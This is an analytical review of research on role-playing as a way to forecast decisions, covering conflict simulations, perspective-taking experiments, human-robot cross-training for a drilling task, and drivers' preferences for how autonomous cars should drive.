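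Questions about the mission in progress predicted team performance better. During each flight, the researchers asked members how many targets their team would photograph by the end. Across 62 teams, the number of members who answered correctly had a correlation of 0.35 with team performance. Part of this correlation may be circular, since the total is easier to predict for a team that reliably photographs every target. Still, asking people about a live situation seems a more promising way to find out whether they could take over a teammate's job than asking them to rate pairs of words.

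### Predicting one's own actions and other people's

Knoblich and Flach (2001), in *Predicting the Effects of Actions*, more directly compared how well people predict their own actions and other people's. They showed people video clips of themselves and of others throwing darts and asked where each dart would land. People predicted their own throws more accurately. The researchers attribute this to people predicting a movement partly with the same system they would use to produce it, which works best when that system produced the movement they are watching.

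People don't always predict their own actions better than other people's. In *Authorship effects in the prediction of handwriting strokes* (2002), Knoblich and colleagues showed people part of a pen movement and asked whether another stroke would follow. People were more accurate with their own writing when the writers had moved freely, but not when the writers had worked within narrow limits. By analogy, acting out someone else's job may reduce accuracy less when the job leaves little room for personal style, as with a fixed checklist.

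Experience of doing an action also seems to help people predict the outcome when someone else does it. Aglioti and colleagues (2008) found that elite basketball players predicted the outcome of free throws better than coaches and sports journalists, who had also watched a great many. This gives some support for having teammates swap roles instead of just watching each other, but the groups were not randomly assigned, so the players may have predicted better for other reasons.

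All three experiments asked people to predict how a movement they were watching would turn out. Acting as a teammate is harder, because the person must choose which action to start. Keller, Knoblich and Repp (2007) came closer to testing this in *Pianists duet better when they play with themselves*. Pianists recorded one part of a duet and later played the other part along with their own recording or someone else's. They kept better time with their own recordings. Each pianist performed both roles, but the researchers measured how well the two parts fitted together, not how well each pianist played either part.

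Researchers do not seem to have had the same people act out both their own job and a teammate's, then judged both performances against a common standard. The paused radar simulation proposed earlier could fill this gap if both people answered for both jobs and researchers checked their answers against those of experienced operators. Everyone would first need equal practice in both jobs, or the test would mainly measure how long each person had spent in each one.

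## Role-playing the parties to a real conflict

Predictions are easier to check for finished disputes than they were in the team experiments, because there is usually a record of how a dispute ended. The forecasting researchers Kesten Green and J. Scott Armstrong used finished disputes to test whether strangers who act out a conflict reach the same decision as the real parties. In their studies, this method, which they call simulated interaction, predicted the real decisions about twice as often as experts did by thinking about the same disputes.

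### How a simulated interaction works

In one dispute, nurses went on strike because management had offered them a much smaller raise than it had given intensive care nurses and junior doctors. Green (2002), in *Forecasting decisions in conflict situations*, had 110 people, mostly students, act this out in groups of five, with two managers, two union negotiators and a mediator. Each person read about the dispute and their role, put on a name badge and stayed in character. The two sides arranged their own meetings, and if they had no deal after 30 minutes they had to accept the mediator.

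Afterwards the players chose the option on a printed list that best matched their decision. In 18 of the 22 groups (82%), the chosen option matched the real settlement, compared with 33% expected from random picks. The hit rate is coarser than the predictive accuracy defined earlier because it scores only the final decision in each role-play, not the choices that led to it.

Armstrong (2001), in *Role Playing*, recommends choosing players who somewhat resemble the people they represent. It isn't clear how much this matters. For a dispute among steel executives, Green cast "natural leaders" as the chairman and people who were good with numbers in the financial roles. Five of the eight groups cast this way matched the real decision, as did five of the nine groups cast at random.

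### The comparison with game theorists

Green's 2002 study compared role-plays with two other ways of forecasting decisions in six conflicts. Game theorists, who use mathematics to study how people should choose when the result depends on what others choose, made forecasts from descriptions of the conflicts. Other people, mostly students, read the descriptions and used their own judgment. On average, 64% of the role-plays matched the real decision, compared with 37% of the game theorists' forecasts, 28% of the unaided forecasts and 27% expected by chance.

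Much of the game theorists' score came from one case, in which a drug company's board decided what to do about a controversial drug called Panalba. The game theorists predicted the decision correctly 84% of the time, compared with 76% for the role-plays. *Assessing game theory, role playing, and unaided judgment* (Armstrong, 2002) excluded this case because nobody played the consumers, so there was no interaction between opposing parties. Without it, the role-plays were right 61% of the time and the game theorists 28%, which is the rate expected by chance. The reason for excluding the case is sensible, but Armstrong applied it after seeing the results.

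Green (2005), in *Game theory, simulated interaction, and unaided judgement for forecasting decisions in conflicts*, also left Panalba out and added three new conflicts: an employee's pay grievance, a telecoms takeover and a 1975 dispute in which Iraq and Syria nearly went to war over water. The combined results, as percentages of forecasts that matched the real decision, were:

| Conflict | Chance | Unaided judgment | Game theorists | Role-plays (number) |
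|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dutch artists and their government | 17 | 5 | 6 | 29 (14) |
| Football players and team owners | 25 | 13 | 29 | 60 (10) |
| Appliance maker and supermarkets | 33 | 15 | 23 | 75 (12) |
| Telecoms takeover | 25 | 29 | 0 | 40 (10) |
| Steel plant investment | 33 | 35 | 22 | 59 (17) |
| Employee's pay grade | 25 | 35 | 43 | 60 (10) |
| Iraq and Syria | 33 | 51 | 75 | 90 (10) |
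| Nurses' pay | 33 | 64 | 50 | 82 (22) |
| Average | 28 | 31 | 31 | 62 (105) |

The percentages in individual rows are unreliable because the samples are small. The 40% for the takeover, for example, is four groups out of ten. But the role-plays were more accurate than the game theorists in all eight conflicts, which would have a probability of (1/2)^8, or about 0.4%, if the two methods were equally good. The most common role-play outcome was correct in seven of the eight conflicts, while the game theorists' most common answer was correct in three.

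Few people would have predicted this result. Before giving talks on the subject, Green and Armstrong asked 77 academics, students, managers and others how accurate each method would be. The median guesses were 50% for game theorists and 40% for role-plays.

### Imagining the other side

People who want to predict an opponent's next move more often imagine being the opponent than recruit students to act out the conflict. In *Role thinking*, Green and Armstrong (2011) tested how accurate predictions are when people only imagine the roles, using nine conflicts. The 27 naval postgraduate students, whom they counted as experts, were right 31% of the time, and 103 undergraduates were right 33% of the time. Chance accuracy was 28%, and role-plays of the same conflicts were 60% accurate.

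*Role Thinking* (2014), a blog review of the study, points out that individuals imagined the roles while groups acted them out. Working together might have helped regardless of the roles. However, Green's thesis, *Forecasting Decisions in Conflicts*, found no sign that collaboration made forecasts more accurate. Group discussion is therefore unlikely to explain such a large gap, though it would be better to test groups that imagine the roles together.

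Psychologists who weren't trying to forecast conflicts have produced much more evidence on imagining. In *Perspective Mistaking*, Eyal, Steffel and Epley (2018) reported 25 experiments on whether imagining another person's perspective helps you understand them. In the first 15, people read emotions from faces or postures, spotted fake smiles or judged who was lying. Those told to take the other person's perspective did slightly worse overall, by about a quarter of a standard deviation. In the first experiment, they identified an average of 17.9 of 24 faces correctly, compared with 19.1 for people without that instruction.

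In the next nine experiments, the participants knew each other or had just met, and in most of them they predicted a partner's or a stranger's tastes and opinions. Taking the other person's perspective again failed to help. It made predictions slightly less accurate on one measure and made no significant difference on two others.

Eyal and colleagues found that the instruction did make people rely less on their own point of view, at least in the first set of experiments. But that only improves a prediction if the person's own view was misleading. Couples tend to have similar tastes, so someone who assumes their partner agrees with them may do better than someone who tries to imagine how the partner differs. In the last experiment, people became more accurate when they learned the other person's views through conversation, but not when they tried to imagine them. Eyal and colleagues conclude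 that people need new information about the other person rather than more thought about what they already know.

That would fit another result in *Forecasting Decisions in Conflicts*. Forecasters who drew on similar past conflicts in a structured way were right 45% of the time, more often than the game theorists but less often than the role-plays.

### Why acting might work when imagining doesn't

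The students who played the nurses' union never talked to the real nurses, so they knew no more about them than someone who only read the description. But they did get responses from the other players. A manager who makes what seems like a fair offer may get an angry refusal and have to deal with it. Green attributes the method's success to this kind of realism, since role-playing keeps the complexity and emotion that a mathematical model leaves out.

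Suppose a dispute involves four moves, and a lone forecaster has a 75% chance of predicting each one correctly. The chance of getting the whole sequence right is 0.75^4, or about 32%. Role-players make the moves instead of predicting them, so role-playing has an advantage only if people react more realistically in a role than they can predict reactions from outside it.

A role can change how people see the facts. Green cites an experiment by Babcock and colleagues (1995), who gave people identical information about a legal dispute and asked what a fair judgment would be. People assigned to represent the complainant gave different answers from those assigned to the defendant, and each group read the material in its own favor. The real parties probably have the same bias, so it may make role-players better stand-ins for them, even though it would handicap a neutral forecaster.

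The Panalba case is a problem for any explanation of role-playing's accuracy that depends on opposing sides. All the players played members of the same board with a common purpose, yet 76% of the role-plays matched the real decision, compared with 34% of unaided forecasts. Perhaps playing a role among colleagues is enough to improve accuracy. Researchers could test this by comparing people who play a role alone, people who play it with allies and people who face an opponent.

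Acting together doesn't necessarily help people understand each other, either. In one of Eyal and colleagues' experiments, MBA students played a partner in a firm and a manager who hoped for promotion. After a 20-minute appraisal meeting, each estimated how likely the other thought the promotion was. Their average errors were between 21 and 28 percentage points, and telling them to take the other's perspective didn't significantly improve any of their judgments. If real negotiators misread each other just as badly, a role-play could reach the same outcome as the real negotiation partly because its players make the same mistakes.

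### Objections to the evidence

Paul Goodwin, and separately Erev, Roth and colleagues, commented on the 2002 study in the same journal, suggesting that game theorists might do better with other types of conflict. In reply, Green added three conflicts in 2005, looking for kinds that game theorists had themselves tried to forecast, such as competition for a shared resource. The game theorists' accuracy was 39% on the new cases, up from 26% on the old ones, but the role-plays scored 63%.

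Nobody knows, however, whether game theory itself would have done better. Green acknowledges that there is no evidence the game theorists built formal models of the disputes. The studies show what game theorists predict when a stranger e-mails them a problem, which is useful to know but doesn't test the best predictions the theory could produce.

The researchers may also have chosen conflicts with unusually surprising endings, which would make unaided judgment look bad. Armstrong checked whether role-playing helped more in the cases people found hard. Role-playing reduced errors by 48% in the three easiest cases and 50% in the three hardest, so he found no sign of this bias.

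That check doesn't fully answer the objection. In the first three conflicts in the table, unaided forecasters did far worse than chance, which suggests that the descriptions misled them. The Dutch government gave in to the artists, for example, and the football players went on strike for most of the season. Without these three cases, the average rises from 31% to 43% for unaided judgment and from 62% to 66% for role-plays. The gap shrinks from 31 points to 23, which is still large. It might shrink further in a random sample of disputes, where the obvious outcome may be more common.

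Players who recognize a dispute could remember how it ended. To prevent this, Green disguised names and details and excluded anyone who correctly identified the case. Nobody recognized the three new conflicts. Someone who knows the ending could also give it away unintentionally when writing the materials. For six of the eight conflicts, the researchers listed the possible decisions after the dispute was over. Role-plays also beat unaided judgment in the other two, the football and nurses' disputes, so hindsight in the lists can't explain the whole effect.

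Scoring the outcomes also required judgment. Two of the 18 nurses' groups counted as successes never reached an agreement. Green asked them what would have happened if they had continued, and they picked the real settlement. Their answers are therefore forecasts by role-players rather than results of a role-play. Without those two groups, the success rate is 16 out of 20, or 80%.

For the 2005 paper, five outside raters scored how useful each possible decision would have been as a forecast. They agreed with one another only modestly, and in three of the eight conflicts most of them thought that no option fully matched what had happened. Role-plays still did best, averaging 6.6 out of 10 for usefulness, compared with 4.3 for game theorists and 4.1 for random choices.

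### Who ran the tests

The method's advocates produced nearly all of the evidence, which is the hardest objection to answer. Armstrong's earlier research supplied 119 of the 158 role-plays in the 2002 study. Armstrong also reports telling Green, with the editor's permission, that the journal would accept the paper as long as Green responded reasonably to the reviewers. Armstrong has promoted the method to managers too, and told Knowledge at Wharton that no other forecasting method had produced such large improvements during a career that began in 1960.

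None of this shows that the results are wrong. Armstrong disclosed the arrangement, and also described a case in which most role-plays got the answer wrong. A negotiation over journal royalties ended with the contract being cancelled. The chance of that outcome based on role-plays was 42%, still higher than the 12% based on unaided judgment.

The figures of 61%, 62% and 60% also come largely from the same role-plays, so they are weaker confirmation than three independent results would be. Of the 105 role-plays in the 2005 averages, 75 came from the 2002 paper, and the 2011 study compared its new forecasts with role-plays from earlier work.

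Armstrong wanted someone who believed in game theory to repeat the study, and Green (2002) made the same request in *Embroiled in a conflict*. There is still no well-known independent replication of the comparison. Later researchers have tested other ways of using human judgment on different problems, such as predicting whether megaprojects will succeed, but their work doesn't show whether a skeptic would get the same results from the same role-plays.

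### The right outcome for the wrong reasons

Even if the 62% holds up, some of the matches are luck. Suppose each role-play either captures the real dispute or matches one of the listed decisions at random. If a share *p* captures the dispute, the hit rate is *p* + (1 − *p*) × 0.28. Setting this equal to 0.62 gives *p* = 0.47, so a little under half of the role-plays would have captured the dispute.

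A role-play can predict the outcome of a dispute even if the players misrepresent the parties. For example, a real union might demand an 8% raise, management might offer 2%, and they might settle on 5%. In the role-play, a timid union negotiator asks for 6%, a generous manager offers 4%, and they also settle on 5%. The settlement is right, although each player's opening position is off by two percentage points. A company that used this role-play to plan its opening offer would badly underestimate the union's demand.

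To measure how accurately people play individual roles, researchers would have to compare what the players say and do with what the real parties said and did at the same points. *The (in)authenticity of simulated talk* (Stokoe, 2013), a study related to communication training, compares role-played conversations with real ones. Green and Armstrong scored only the final decisions, so their results are good evidence that a group can predict how a dispute will end, but not that any one player can show how a particular negotiator will behave.

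## A person and a robot trade places at a drilling task

Unlike the conflict studies, the drilling experiment by Nikolaidis and Shah scored individual actions. A person acted as the driller, the robot learned a policy from the demonstration, and the researchers then compared the robot's drilling with what that person said they wanted. Because the robot initially worked in a way that clashed with the person's preference, nobody was trying to imitate it, so the experiment measured preference accuracy.

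### How the robot represents the job

The robot's program models the job as a Markov decision process, a standard model of an agent that acts step by step without knowing exactly what will happen next. The process has the states, actions and rewards introduced earlier, plus a transition function T(s, a, s′), which gives the probability that the job moves from state s to state s′ when the robot takes action a. R(s, a) is the reward for taking action a in state s. The bench has three holes, and each can be empty, hold a loose screw or hold a drilled one, so there are 3 × 3 × 3 = 27 states.

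"Markov" means that the probabilities depend only on the current state and action, and not on how the job got there.

Nikolaidis and Shah use T to describe the worker, whereas in many robots' models it describes the physical world, such as the chance that a wheel slips. Their robot is uncertain only about what the worker will do next. T is therefore the robot's interpositional knowledge, and the policy is its knowledge of its own job.

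The program finds the policy by a method called value iteration. The value of an action is its immediate reward plus 0.9 times the value of the best action available afterwards, averaged over the states that the worker's next move might lead to:

Q(s, a) = R(s, a) + 0.9 × Σ T(s, a, s′) × max Q(s′, a′)

The computer starts from rough values and applies the formula repeatedly until they settle. In each state, the robot then takes the action with the highest value.

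### One round of training

A round begins with the forward phase, in which the worker places screws, the robot drills and the program updates T. Suppose the worker always places the screws in the order A, B, C, but the robot doesn't know this. The designer can set T as if the robot had seen four rounds, two in which the worker placed B after A and two in which the worker placed C after A. After one real round, the estimated probability that B follows A is 3/5, or 60%. After three rounds it is 5/7, or 71%. If the designer had started with 40 imaginary rounds, the estimate would hardly have changed.

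In the rotation phase, the worker drills and the robot places the screws. The robot chooses each placement by drawing from T, so after one round it would follow A with B 60% of the time. It therefore stands in for the worker, though not very well until T improves. *Efficient Model Learning for Human-Robot Collaborative Tasks* used data from 18 people who swapped roles in this way. The robot's placement order matched the person's 88% of the time, so people mostly demonstrated drilling in situations they would have created themselves.

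For each state the worker meets as the driller, the program adds a constant to the reward for the action they took:

R(s, a) ← R(s, a) + r

It then runs value iteration again with the new T and R, and the next round begins. Nikolaidis and Shah offer this rule as one example of how to update the rewards, and note that inverse reinforcement learning could be used instead.

### How a slip becomes a reward

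Suppose the worker wants the robot to drill screw A immediately but wait to drill B until C is in place, because the worker steadies the plate with a hand near B. The robot starts with a reward of 1 for waiting while any hole is empty, 1 for each screw it drills after every hole is full, and 0 for anything else. The constant r is 10. To simplify the arithmetic, assume the robot already knows that the worker places A, B and C in that order.

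The important decision comes after the robot has drilled A, when B is loose and the third hole is empty. Before training, waiting is worth 1 + 0.9 × 1 + 0.81 × 1 = 2.71, because the robot collects a point now and another for each of the two screws it drills later. Drilling B immediately is worth 0.9 × 1 = 0.9.

In the first rotation phase, the worker forgets about the plate and drills all three screws as they go in. The program adds 10 to the reward for each of these actions. Drilling B immediately is now worth 10 + 0.9 × 11 = 19.9, while waiting is worth 1 + 0.9 × 1 + 0.81 × 11 = 10.81. In the second round, the worker remembers to wait.

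| | Drilling B at once | Waiting for C | Robot's choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.9 | 2.7 | wait |
| After the slip | 19.9 | 10.8 | drill |
| After one correct round | 28.9 | 37.9 | wait |

The program treats the slip like a preference. It never subtracts points, so the mistaken action keeps its 10 points and correct demonstrations have to outweigh them.

Some mistakes take longer to correct. If the worker wants B drilled at once but waits by mistake in the first round, a correct second round leaves the values at 28.9 for drilling and 37.9 for waiting, so the robot still waits. After a third round, also correct, drilling leads by 47.9 to 46.0, and the robot drills. The mistaken wait is harder to undo because it adds a step to the job, and each demonstrated step earns 10 points.

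A pause could do more damage. If the worker hesitates once after all three screws are in, and the program records this as a wait, the robot can earn 10 points per step by never drilling again. This is worth 10/(1 − 0.9) = 100, while drilling the three screws is worth less than 30. A designer who uses this rule needs to ensure the program ignores such pauses.

### What the experiment found

Nikolaidis and Shah asked 36 people recruited from MIT to describe, aloud and in writing, how they would like to do the job. The researchers then gave the robot a starting policy that clearly differed from those preferences.

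The researchers randomly assigned people to train an animated version of an industrial robot called Abbie in one of two ways. One group swapped roles with the robot. The other group always placed the screws and rated each of the robot's actions as good, neutral or bad, which gave it a reward of r, 0 or −r. The robot learned from these ratings with Sarsa(λ), an algorithm that, after each reward, updates its estimates of how good actions are and passes some of the credit back to earlier actions. The average scores are consistent with 19 people swapping roles and 17 giving ratings.

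After training, each person chose what the robot should do at each stage of the job. The robot's policy matched 96% of these choices in the role-swapping group and 75% in the rating group. If each person's score covered three drilling actions, these rates correspond to about 2 mismatches out of 57 choices in the first group and 13 out of 51 in the second.

Everyone then did the job with the real Abbie and answered questions on a five-point scale:

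| Statement | Swapped roles | Gave ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Abbie drilled exactly as I prefer (last training round) | 4.52 | 2.71 |
| Abbie drilled exactly as I prefer (real robot) | 4.74 | 3.12 |
| I trusted Abbie to do the right thing at the right time | 3.84 | 2.82 |
| Abbie perceives my preferences accurately | 4.16 | 2.76 |
| Abbie doesn't understand how I am trying to do the task | 1.89 | 3.24 |

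All of these differences were statistically significant. The groups did not differ significantly in how comfortable they felt working close to the robot, or in whether they thought they and Abbie shared goals.

The researchers also measured how smoothly the pairs worked together, but only for the 20 people who wanted to place the next screw while Abbie drilled the previous one. An analyst who didn't know which group each person was in took the timings from video. In the role-swapping group, the person and the robot moved at the same time for 5.44 seconds on average, 71% longer than the 3.18 seconds in the rating group.

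People who had swapped roles spent 7.19 seconds waiting for the robot, 29% less than the 10.17 seconds for those who had given ratings. The paper calls this a 41% reduction, and MIT News repeated the figure, but 41% is how much longer the rating group waited.

### Whether the role swap made the difference

The two groups differed in much more than whether they swapped roles. A demonstration shows the robot which action to take, but "bad" only rules one out. One robot also replanned the whole job after each round, while the other adjusted its estimates one action at a time. Swapping roles took slightly longer too, although the researchers couldn't measure training time reliably because people kept stopping to talk to them.

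The experiment needed a third group that showed the robot when to drill without taking its place, to isolate the effect of acting out the role. For example, the robot could have learned from people's clicks on a diagram of the bench, using the same algorithm. If that group had also reached 96%, the advantage would have come from demonstrations in general. Without that group, the experiment shows only that one complete training method worked better than another.

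In MIT News, Shah suggests instead that teamwork improves because switching roles makes the person better at adapting to the robot and predicting what it will do. If so, taking a turn with the drill would help even if the robot learned nothing from it. Researchers could test this by having people swap roles and then discarding the demonstrations.

The person's adaptation could well explain some of the extra trust and simultaneous movement. It less convincingly explains the 96% match, because the robot started with a policy that contradicted people's stated preferences and most people kept those preferences. Still, the researchers used preferences that people gave after training, when they had just acted them out.

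The smoother teamwork may also follow directly from the better match. All 20 people in that analysis wanted to work at the same time as the robot, which is impossible if the robot waits until every screw is in. Nikolaidis and Shah report that some people stood idle for this reason, while others waited because they weren't sure what the robot would do.

The task was also easy to role-act, because people controlled a virtual robot and never had to aim a drill or judge how hard to press. This removed most of the embodiment gap. From the 96% we can therefore conclude that people can show a robot when to drill and in what order, but we learn very little about whether they could show it how to drill.

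The researchers also did not score how well the job went. They left completion time for later work because it depended mostly on how each person preferred to do the task. For example, someone who likes to place all the screws first may get a robot that matches that preference perfectly but works slowly.

In *Mathematical Models of Adaptation in Human-Robot Collaboration* (2017), Nikolaidis, Forlizzi and colleagues acknowledge that cross-training casts the person as leader and the robot as assistant. In later experiments, they let the robot push for a better way of doing a task, such as carrying a table, and give in if the person wouldn't adapt. Teams performed better than when the robot just followed the person's preference, and people trusted the robot about as much. A demonstration can therefore accurately show what someone wants and still teach the robot a worse method.

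The experiment nearly provided a fair comparison between people demonstrating their own role and acting out the robot's, since the same people placed screws and drilled them in the same session. Right after training, before working with the real robot, they also chose which screw they would place at each stage. But the researchers reported a match with stated preferences only for drilling, so there is no equivalent figure for placing screws, which was the people's own job.

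### People who changed their approach

The main paper reports that 28 of the 36 participants kept the same preference throughout, which leaves eight who didn't. In *Human-Robot Collaboration in Manufacturing*, Nikolaidis, Lasota and colleagues describe only six people who changed strategy or were otherwise inconsistent. One of those six was in fact consistent, but the robot had failed to learn what that person wanted.

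The other five changed the order in which they placed the screws. One did so to see how the robot would cope with someone who had two preferences. Another trained with the order C, B, A and switched to A, B, C with the real robot without realizing it.

None of the five descriptions mentions a change in how soon the robot should drill. People may have been more consistent about the robot's part than about their own, although five cases are too few to be confident. This would make sense because the order of three identical screws hardly matters to the person placing them, while a robot that drills at the wrong time is annoying.

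The researchers tracked the robot's uncertainty about the worker using entropy. For one state, entropy is −Σ p log₂ p, where p is the probability of each possible next move. It is 1 bit if B and C are equally likely, 0.86 bits if their probabilities are 71% and 29%, and 0 if the robot is certain. The entropy rate is the average entropy over the states in the job, weighted by how often each comes up.

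Among the 28 consistent participants, the entropy rate fell significantly further in the role-swapping group. It rose sharply for the person who unknowingly switched to A, B, C. *Improved human–robot team performance through cross-training* (Nikolaidis, Lasota and colleagues, 2015), the journal version of the research, discusses using this measure to detect human errors as they happen.

The entropy rate would be of limited use for catching errors in a demonstration where the worker acts out the robot's role. It depends on T, which the program updates while the worker places screws. When the worker makes a mistake with the drill, the program changes R instead, so the mistake with screw B would show up indirectly at best.

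The entropy rate can also miss changes in placement. One person in the rating group changed the order early on, and the rate barely changed. It counts only the states on the person's preferred route through the job, and the pair never reached most of them because this robot hadn't learned to drill promptly.

That also weakens the comparison between the groups. A robot that has learned to drill on time reaches the preferred states more often and collects more data about them, so its uncertainty can fall faster even if the worker is no more predictable.

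### When the worker does something new

A robot can learn a demonstration perfectly and still fail to handle a small change. Suppose the worker wants each screw drilled as soon as it is placed and demonstrates this with the order A, B, C. Later, with the robot drilling, the worker places C straight after A. Nobody has demonstrated drilling C before B is placed, so that action has earned no extra reward. With the numbers used above, the robot returns to its earlier behavior and waits.

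A demonstration of this kind passes through only 5 of the 27 states. With ten screws, it would pass through 12 of 59,049.

*Efficient Model Learning for Human-Robot Collaborative Tasks* examined the problem in simulation. At each step, a simulated worker either repeated what a real participant had done or, with probability ε, placed a screw at random. When ε was zero, the cross-trained policy earned about as much reward as a newer method. As ε increased, only the cross-trained policy did worse. *Computational formulation, modeling and evaluation of human-robot team training techniques* (Nikolaidis, 2014) likewise concludes that the policies are not robust when people behave differently after training.

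Random placements are probably a harsher test than anything a real worker would do, and most participants repeated the order they had demonstrated. But at least two people in the original experiment used a different order with the real robot than in their last training round, so the problem can occur in practice.

The newer method pools demonstrations from different people. It sorted the 18 participants into a "safe" type, who wanted all the screws in place before drilling began, and an "efficient" type, who wanted each screw drilled immediately. The sorting matched an expert's labels 96.5% of the time. The robot then used inverse reinforcement learning to infer one set of rewards for each type. A new worker who places C early can benefit from a demonstration by someone else who did the same.

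Pooling works less well for people with unusual preferences. The robot would have to treat the worker who wants only screw B held back as either "safe" or "efficient", though they are neither. Cross-training can learn that preference, but Nikolaidis and colleagues say that learning a separate model for each person takes a tedious number of rounds for a complex task.

### Practicing variations without swapping roles

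Ramakrishnan, Zhang and Shah (2017), in *Perturbation Training for Human-Robot Teams*, gave up role-swapping. They argue that it becomes impractical when a team is large or its members' jobs are very different. Instead, they adapted perturbation training, in which people keep their own jobs and practice under changing conditions. Gorman and colleagues had used this method with human teams.

In the main experiment, 36 people each worked with a simulated robot to put out five house fires. Wind made the fires spread, and dry conditions made houses burn down sooner. Each team practiced for six rounds, either under three different conditions or under the same one, and then did three new tasks. In one of the two groups with varied practice, the robot used AdaPT, an algorithm that stores what it learns under each condition and uses it in new ones. In the other, the robot used an ordinary learning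 algorithm.

The AdaPT teams did significantly better than teams with repetitive practice on one of the three tests. They did better on average on a second, but not significantly, and there was no significant difference on the third, which used familiar weather. They also beat the teams with varied practice and an ordinary algorithm on two of the tests. The robot therefore needed both varied practice and a good way to use it. Another 12 people trained in simulation and then worked with a physical robot, and they did at least as well on average as those who stayed in the simulation.

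Ramakrishnan and colleagues didn't include a cross-trained group, so their experiment doesn't show which kind of training is better for human-robot teams. People in the experiment could specify what the robot should do in a different way, by suggesting which fire it should tackle. The robot could refuse if it calculated that another choice would earn sufficiently more reward.

A check like that could have caught some of the slips in the drilling task. But the fire robot could judge a suggestion only because its designers had already specified the rewards for putting out fires. The drilling robot was still learning what the worker wanted, so it had no independent way to tell when a demonstration was wrong.

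### Explaining the role while acting it

The demonstrator can also reduce misunderstandings by talking. In *Interactive Program Generation for Modeling Collaborative Physical Activities from Narrated Demonstrations*, Kim, He and colleagues (2025) tested this with 20 experienced soccer players. Each wore a headset that added virtual teammates and opponents to a real lawn. They played the role they wanted to teach, acting out a tactic twice and explaining it as they went.

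An AI model that handles both images and text turned the recordings into a program that controlled a virtual player. Participants watched the program play and scored it against a checklist they had seen before teaching. They also sketched the decisions they had in mind and compared the sketch with a diagram of the program.

On the first attempt, the programs scored an average of 70% on the checklist and included 77% of the elements in the participants' sketches. Most people then made one round of corrections. The match with the sketches rose by an average of 17 percentage points among the 12 people in that analysis. The checklist score rose by 7 points, which was not statistically significant, and seven of the 20 participants improved on neither measure.

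These scores are lower than the drilling robot's 96%, but soccer is much harder to specify than the timing of three screws. Some errors came from the AI model rather than the acting. One participant moved to the side of the field while staying close to the teammate with the ball, and said to "move around here" to lure the opponent away. The program sent its player to any spot on that side, including some near the goal, because the model missed that the player should stay close to the teammate, which the participant had shown but not said. Kim and colleagues used a small OpenAI model, and a newer one would probably make fewer such mistakes.

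Good explanations seemed to help. Of the ten people whose programs scored above 80% on at least one measure, nine had explained the purpose of their actions and seven had described what to do if things turned out differently. A player who says "shoot if there's an opening, otherwise pass" covers a situation that may never come up in the demonstration. The cross-trained drilling robot struggled with such situations. But the researchers noticed this pattern afterwards and didn't test it by asking some people to explain more than others.

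The method may also work in factories. In a small trial, three people taught a robot to fetch a box when a worker raised a hand, and each person's program did what they intended.

The soccer players had a problem similar to that of people who drill while a robot places the screws, because the other players followed a script. Eight of the 20 said these players behaved unrealistically. One complained that the defenders were so slow that there was no real pressure. People may demonstrate different tactics against slow defenders than they would use against fast ones.

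Kim and colleagues also asked participants to keep their corrections consistent with their first demonstration, even if they had since thought of a better tactic. This made it easier to compare the programs before and after feedback. But it means the scores measure how well the programs captured people's first ideas, and people might want something different after seeing those ideas played out.

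## Drivers who show a car how they want to be driven

Someone teaching a car to drive has an advantage over a doctor playing a nurse, because they have usually done the job for years. They know the controls and the rules of the road, and the car can steer and brake in much the same way whether a person or the software is driving. An engineer might therefore record a person's commute for a week and have the car copy it.

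Once the car takes over, the driver who taught it becomes a passenger, and may not enjoy being driven the way they drive. An ordinary commute is an own-role demonstration, and becomes a role-acted one only if the driver deliberately drives the way the car should. Engineers have often ignored this difference. Haselberger, Böhle and colleagues (2024) write in *Exploring the Influence of Driving Context on Lateral Driving Style Preferences* that the dominant assumption in the field, though papers rarely state it outright, is that drivers want a car to mirror their own style.

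### Riding in a copy of one's own driving

*Do You Want Your Autonomous Car To Drive Like You?* (Basu, Yang and colleagues, 2018; first presented in 2017) tested the assumption that people want an autonomous car to drive as they do. The participants were 15 students, most of them aged 18 to 24. They drove 9.6 miles in a simulator with a steering wheel, pedals and a projection screen, and were told to drive as they would on real roads. In a later session they rode as passengers through parts of the same route in four styles: their own, another participant's, an aggressive one and a defensive one.

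The aggressive and defensive styles also came from demonstrations. Overall, 13 of the 15 students fell between the two in how defensively they drove, so people can evidently act out a crude driving style.

The students didn't know that one of the rides was their own. In pilot tests, people had recognized their own driving from quirks of the simulator, such as stopping too early because the brake was stiff. So the researchers changed the scenery and the order of the tasks, and smoothed out some of the side-to-side wobble on the expressway.

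To compare the driving styles, the researchers gave each one a defensiveness score. They measured features such as the distance to the car ahead and the speed in a turn, normalized each feature across the participants, and reversed the sign for speeds so that a higher number always meant more defensive driving. They averaged the features to get a score for each task, then averaged the scores from the four test tasks to get an overall score.

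For example, a driver who starts braking 40 meters before an intersection, where the average is 30 and the standard deviation is 10, scores +1 for braking. If the same driver turns at 20 mph, where the average is 16 and the standard deviation is 4, the turn scores −1 after the sign change. The two scores average to 0, the same as for someone who is average in both respects, so the combined score can miss differences that a passenger would notice.

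Nine of the 15 students preferred a style other than their own on at least one task. The other six presumably rated their own driving highest, or tied for highest, on all four. On average, the preferred styles were significantly more defensive than the students' own. When each task was considered separately, the difference was significant only for changing lanes while another car approached fast and for turning left at a traffic light.

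The difference went the other way in one task, where a car ahead slowed down and the driver had to change lanes and then move back. In this task, people on average preferred a more aggressive style than their own. Several students had left more room than the defensive car did, and one of them complained that a replay of their own driving left more room than they would have.

The cars on offer may explain this exception. On this task the defensive car scored −0.22 and the aggressive car −0.77. If the average student scored about zero, both cars were more aggressive than the average student, and even people choosing at random would tend to get a car more aggressive than their own driving. Because the experiment offered only four styles, it also can't show how defensive a car people would ideally like.

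### Mistaken about their own style

The students tended to prefer the style they believed was theirs. Depending on the task, 80% to 93% of them chose as their favorite the style they had rated most similar to their own driving. The defensiveness of their favorite style and that of the style they believed was theirs had a correlation of 0.86. But the correlation between the style they believed was theirs and their actual style was only 0.40, and 46% to 67% of them misidentified their own style, depending on the task. Basu and colleagues conclude that people want a car to drive the way they think they drive.

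Those error rates are lower than the 75% expected from guessing among four rides, so the students apparently had some idea of how they drove.

The correlations are also less certain than they look. Each student gave about four answers, and the researchers treated all 60 or so as separate data points. If each person's answers are very similar, the effective sample size is closer to 15, and a correlation would have to reach about 0.51 to be significant at the 5% level. The correlation of 0.86 is well above that threshold, but the 0.40 is below it.

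The 0.86 could also mean that liking a ride led students to believe it resembled their own driving. They rated both the liking and the resemblance in the same interview, and people who think they drive well may assume that a pleasant ride must be like theirs. Under either interpretation, a recording of their actual driving would be an unreliable guide to what they want.

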